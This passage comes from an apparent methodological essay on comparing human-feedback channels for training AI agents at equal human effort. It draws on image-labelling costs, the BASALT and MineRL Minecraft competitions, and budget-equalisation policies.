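In the delivery example, the constraint and the labels both cover the range from 25% to 72%. The constraint saves four hours on average over that range, but at 72% the labels save seven hours. Between 70% and 72%, the average saving is zero. Le Scao and Rush similarly note that stretching the accuracy scale to give more weight to gains near the top raised the prompt's value on some tasks and lowered it on others. It is therefore best to publish the average together with the curves.

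The calculation also doesn't show where the advantage comes from. With random first names in place of answers such as "yes" and "no", the prompt on MNLI was still worth 3,355 examples, so the meaning of the answer words contributed little there. On CB, a task with only 250 examples, the same change reduced the prompt's value from 90 examples to 12. The prompts came from earlier research, so the calculation counts the examples but not the time spent writing the prompts. A comparison between channels would have to add that time.

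### Equal hours in image labelling

Researchers who train programs to find objects in photographs have compared kinds of labels at equal human time. A person can name the objects in a photograph, click once on each, or trace their outlines, which takes much longer. *What's the Point* (2015) set the budget at the time needed to name the objects in all 10,582 training images, about 60 hours, and worked out how many images people could label in each of the other ways in that time. It reports that programs trained on the clicks were the most accurate at that budget. Repeating the comparison at a second budget of 800 hours would have shown whether clicks were still the most accurate, but the paper left that for later work.

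*Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) takes the same approach with a budget of 8.13 hours, enough to name the objects in 1,464 images, click on them in 1,325 or trace them in 122. A method that learned from clicks again did best. The image counts are based on earlier measurements of 20.0 seconds per image for naming, 22.1 for clicking and 239.7 for tracing. *P2Object* (2025) gives far shorter times for the same photo collection, 1.5 seconds for naming and 1.87 for clicking.

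With the shorter time, 8.13 hours would be enough to click on more than 15,000 images instead of 1,325. The comparison between naming and clicking hardly changes, because both became faster by a similar factor. But a researcher who combined the new time for clicking with the old one for tracing would conclude that clicking on 128 images takes as long as tracing one, whereas using the old times for both gives 11 images. The times for all channels should therefore come from the same test, with the same people and tools where possible.

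The delivery example is just as sensitive. If each comparison took 6 seconds instead of 12, the labels would overtake the constraint at about 10 hours instead of 24, with no change in how well the robot learned.

### What BASALT's ten hours covered

In the BASALT competition, Shah and colleagues took a "no-holds-barred" approach, letting teams use any method and any source of human feedback as long as they did not extract hidden information from the game's software. They still limited computing and online feedback, because they had to be able to afford to retrain the leading agents, didn't want the prize to go to whoever bought the largest network and the most feedback, and hoped to encourage methods that use feedback efficiently.

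The organisers retrained the finalists' agents with up to four days of computing and ten hours of online feedback, which each team could divide among the four tasks as it liked. Online feedback meant answers that the training program requested from a person while it ran.

The winning team, KAIROS, combined learning with a lot of hand-written code, as described in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021). People labelled 81,888 frames from the supplied recordings with 13 labels, such as "inside a cave" or "has animals". A classifier learned to recognise these situations, and a hand-written program used its output to decide what the agent did next. The agent learned to move around by imitating the recordings. For harder steps, such as building a pen, the designers wrote out the sequence of actions.

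AIcrowd's published rules applied the ten-hour limit to "in-the-loop" feedback, so it covered neither the team's labels, which were added to existing recordings, nor the engineering. Shah and colleagues state in the retrospective that none of the top teams used online feedback, so by the official count the winners had used none of their ten hours.

Goecks and colleagues don't report how long the labelling took. Labelling 81,888 frames in ten hours would mean labelling one every 0.44 seconds. At one second per frame, the work would take nearly 23 hours. Parts of it may have gone very fast, because one key press labelled a frame and brought up the next, and neighbouring frames in a video look much alike.

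Under a separate rule meant to keep out large datasets, the organisers deleted files larger than 30 megabytes before retraining. But many hours of human judgment can fit within that limit. The organisers had already supplied the frames, and 13 yes-or-no labels for each of 81,888 frames take up only about 130 kilobytes.

The team's own tests don't show how much the labels contributed, because each agent had either both the labels and the hand-written code or neither. Seven judges made 268 comparisons between four kinds of player. The average TrueSkill rating for doing the task best was 20.3 for an agent that only imitated the recordings, 24.2 for one described as engineered, 25.5 for the full system and 32.6 for people. The engineered agent differed from the full system only in how it moved around, so it still used the classifier and its 81,888 labels.

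The official ranking doesn't show that the extra work improved overall performance either. KAIROS finished first with an average score of 0.67. The second team, obsidian, scored 0.61 with a general imitation method and no human input beyond the supplied recordings, and the third, NotYourRL, scored 0.55. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that another round of judging would reorder these three. KAIROS scored much higher than obsidian on the waterfall task, 2.81 against 0.21, but lower on the other three.

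### An accurate reward model that did not help

The NotYourRL team planned to use preference labels, but ran short of time and had a program produce them from three rules. The program ranked any clip of a human player above any clip of an agent, an agent's clip above one of random behaviour, and a later clip above an earlier one. The reward model fitted to these labels predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training with this reward model did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted one trained only by imitation.

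A reward model can be accurate on such labels without learning much about the task. Suppose 60% of the pairs contain one human clip and one agent clip. A model that recognises human play and guesses on the other pairs would be right 80% of the time, but it would not help an agent learn where to build a pen. The team similarly suspected that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. They expected real human labels to work better but did not test them. The third-place result is therefore not evidence for or against preference labels. As in Metz and colleagues' experiments, a reward model that scored well did not ensure a good agent.

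Preference labels got a somewhat fuller trial in 2022, when teams could start from a network that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft. The rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* explicitly allowed teams to use hand-coded knowledge and small datasets of their own. In-the-loop feedback was again the only human input with a limit, which was ten hours. The winning team, GoUp, used about 26,000 hand-labelled images and scripts, and scored an average of 0.73. Two teams that built systems to learn from preferences, KAIROS and KABasalt, scored −0.36 and −0.38, close to the imitation baseline's −0.32. Two human players scored above 2.

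KAIROS had won the year before with labelled images and scripts. According to Milani and colleagues, it chose in 2022 to follow the competition's purpose of promoting learning from human feedback, and received a research prize despite its low score. The two results suggest that hand-written knowledge was the more reliable way to win with the tools of the time. They don't show how the approaches compare for the same human effort, because nobody recorded the hours that went into the scripts, and KABasalt had to spend effort making incompatible software work together before it could learn from preferences.

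### Whether to equalise at all

A researcher can give every channel the same amount of one resource. Nobody can then win by using more of it, and readers can easily understand the result. MineRL Diamond, a sister contest in which agents had to obtain a diamond, applied this policy strictly to computing. AIcrowd limited the contest's research track to 8 million samples from the game and less than four days of training. The organisers also disguised the names of the agent's actions and most of its observations to keep out hand-coded knowledge.

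The main objection is that the choice of resource can decide which method wins. In the delivery example, the constraint beats the labels when both get 16 hours. Suppose instead that both get $480, that designers earn $60 an hour and labellers $20, and that a designer does the four hours of set-up for the labels. The budget then pays for 8 hours on the constraint or all 16 on the labels, and the labels win by 63% to 60%. Competitors also move their work to stages that aren't counted, as KAIROS legitimately did with its offline labels. Stricter rules can prevent this, but Milani and colleagues point out that organisers then have to check compliance and keep explaining what the rules allow.

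Another policy is to leave resources unequal and report the hours by type of worker, labels, training runs, computing and any material from earlier projects that each channel used. This suits researchers who want to learn from finished projects, and it lets readers apply their own wages and prices. If one channel used less of every resource and still produced the better agent, the report is enough to decide the comparison. Usually one channel uses more of one resource and less of another, as in the backflip experiment, and the report can't show which would have produced the better agent with equal resources.

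The remaining policy, arguably the most realistic, gives each channel as much work as its users normally put in. A four-hour budget makes little sense for preference labels when set-up takes all four hours, and a team choosing between channels wants to know how each performs when people use it properly. Shah and colleagues defended BASALT's open rules on similar grounds, arguing that people face no restrictions on how they build AI systems in the real world.

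The effort customarily spent on a channel reflects past prices and funding as much as what the channel needs. Suppose designers usually spend 6 hours on a reward function, while label projects usually take 32. In the delivery example, the labels would reach 79% and the reward function about 48%. A designer who also had 32 hours would reach 68%, so roughly two thirds of the gap comes from the extra time, but a reader who saw only the first comparison would attribute all of it to the labels.

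The effort curves remove most of the conflict between these policies. The researcher records every resource and includes each channel's usual budget among the levels tested, so readers can compare the channels at equal hours or recalculate the curves in money. But the curves take a lot of human work, 900 hours for the small delivery study. A team that can test only one budget should equalise human hours, at about the number it would use on a real project, and report the other resources alongside the result. That would show which channel to use for that project, but not whether a few more hours would have changed the answer.
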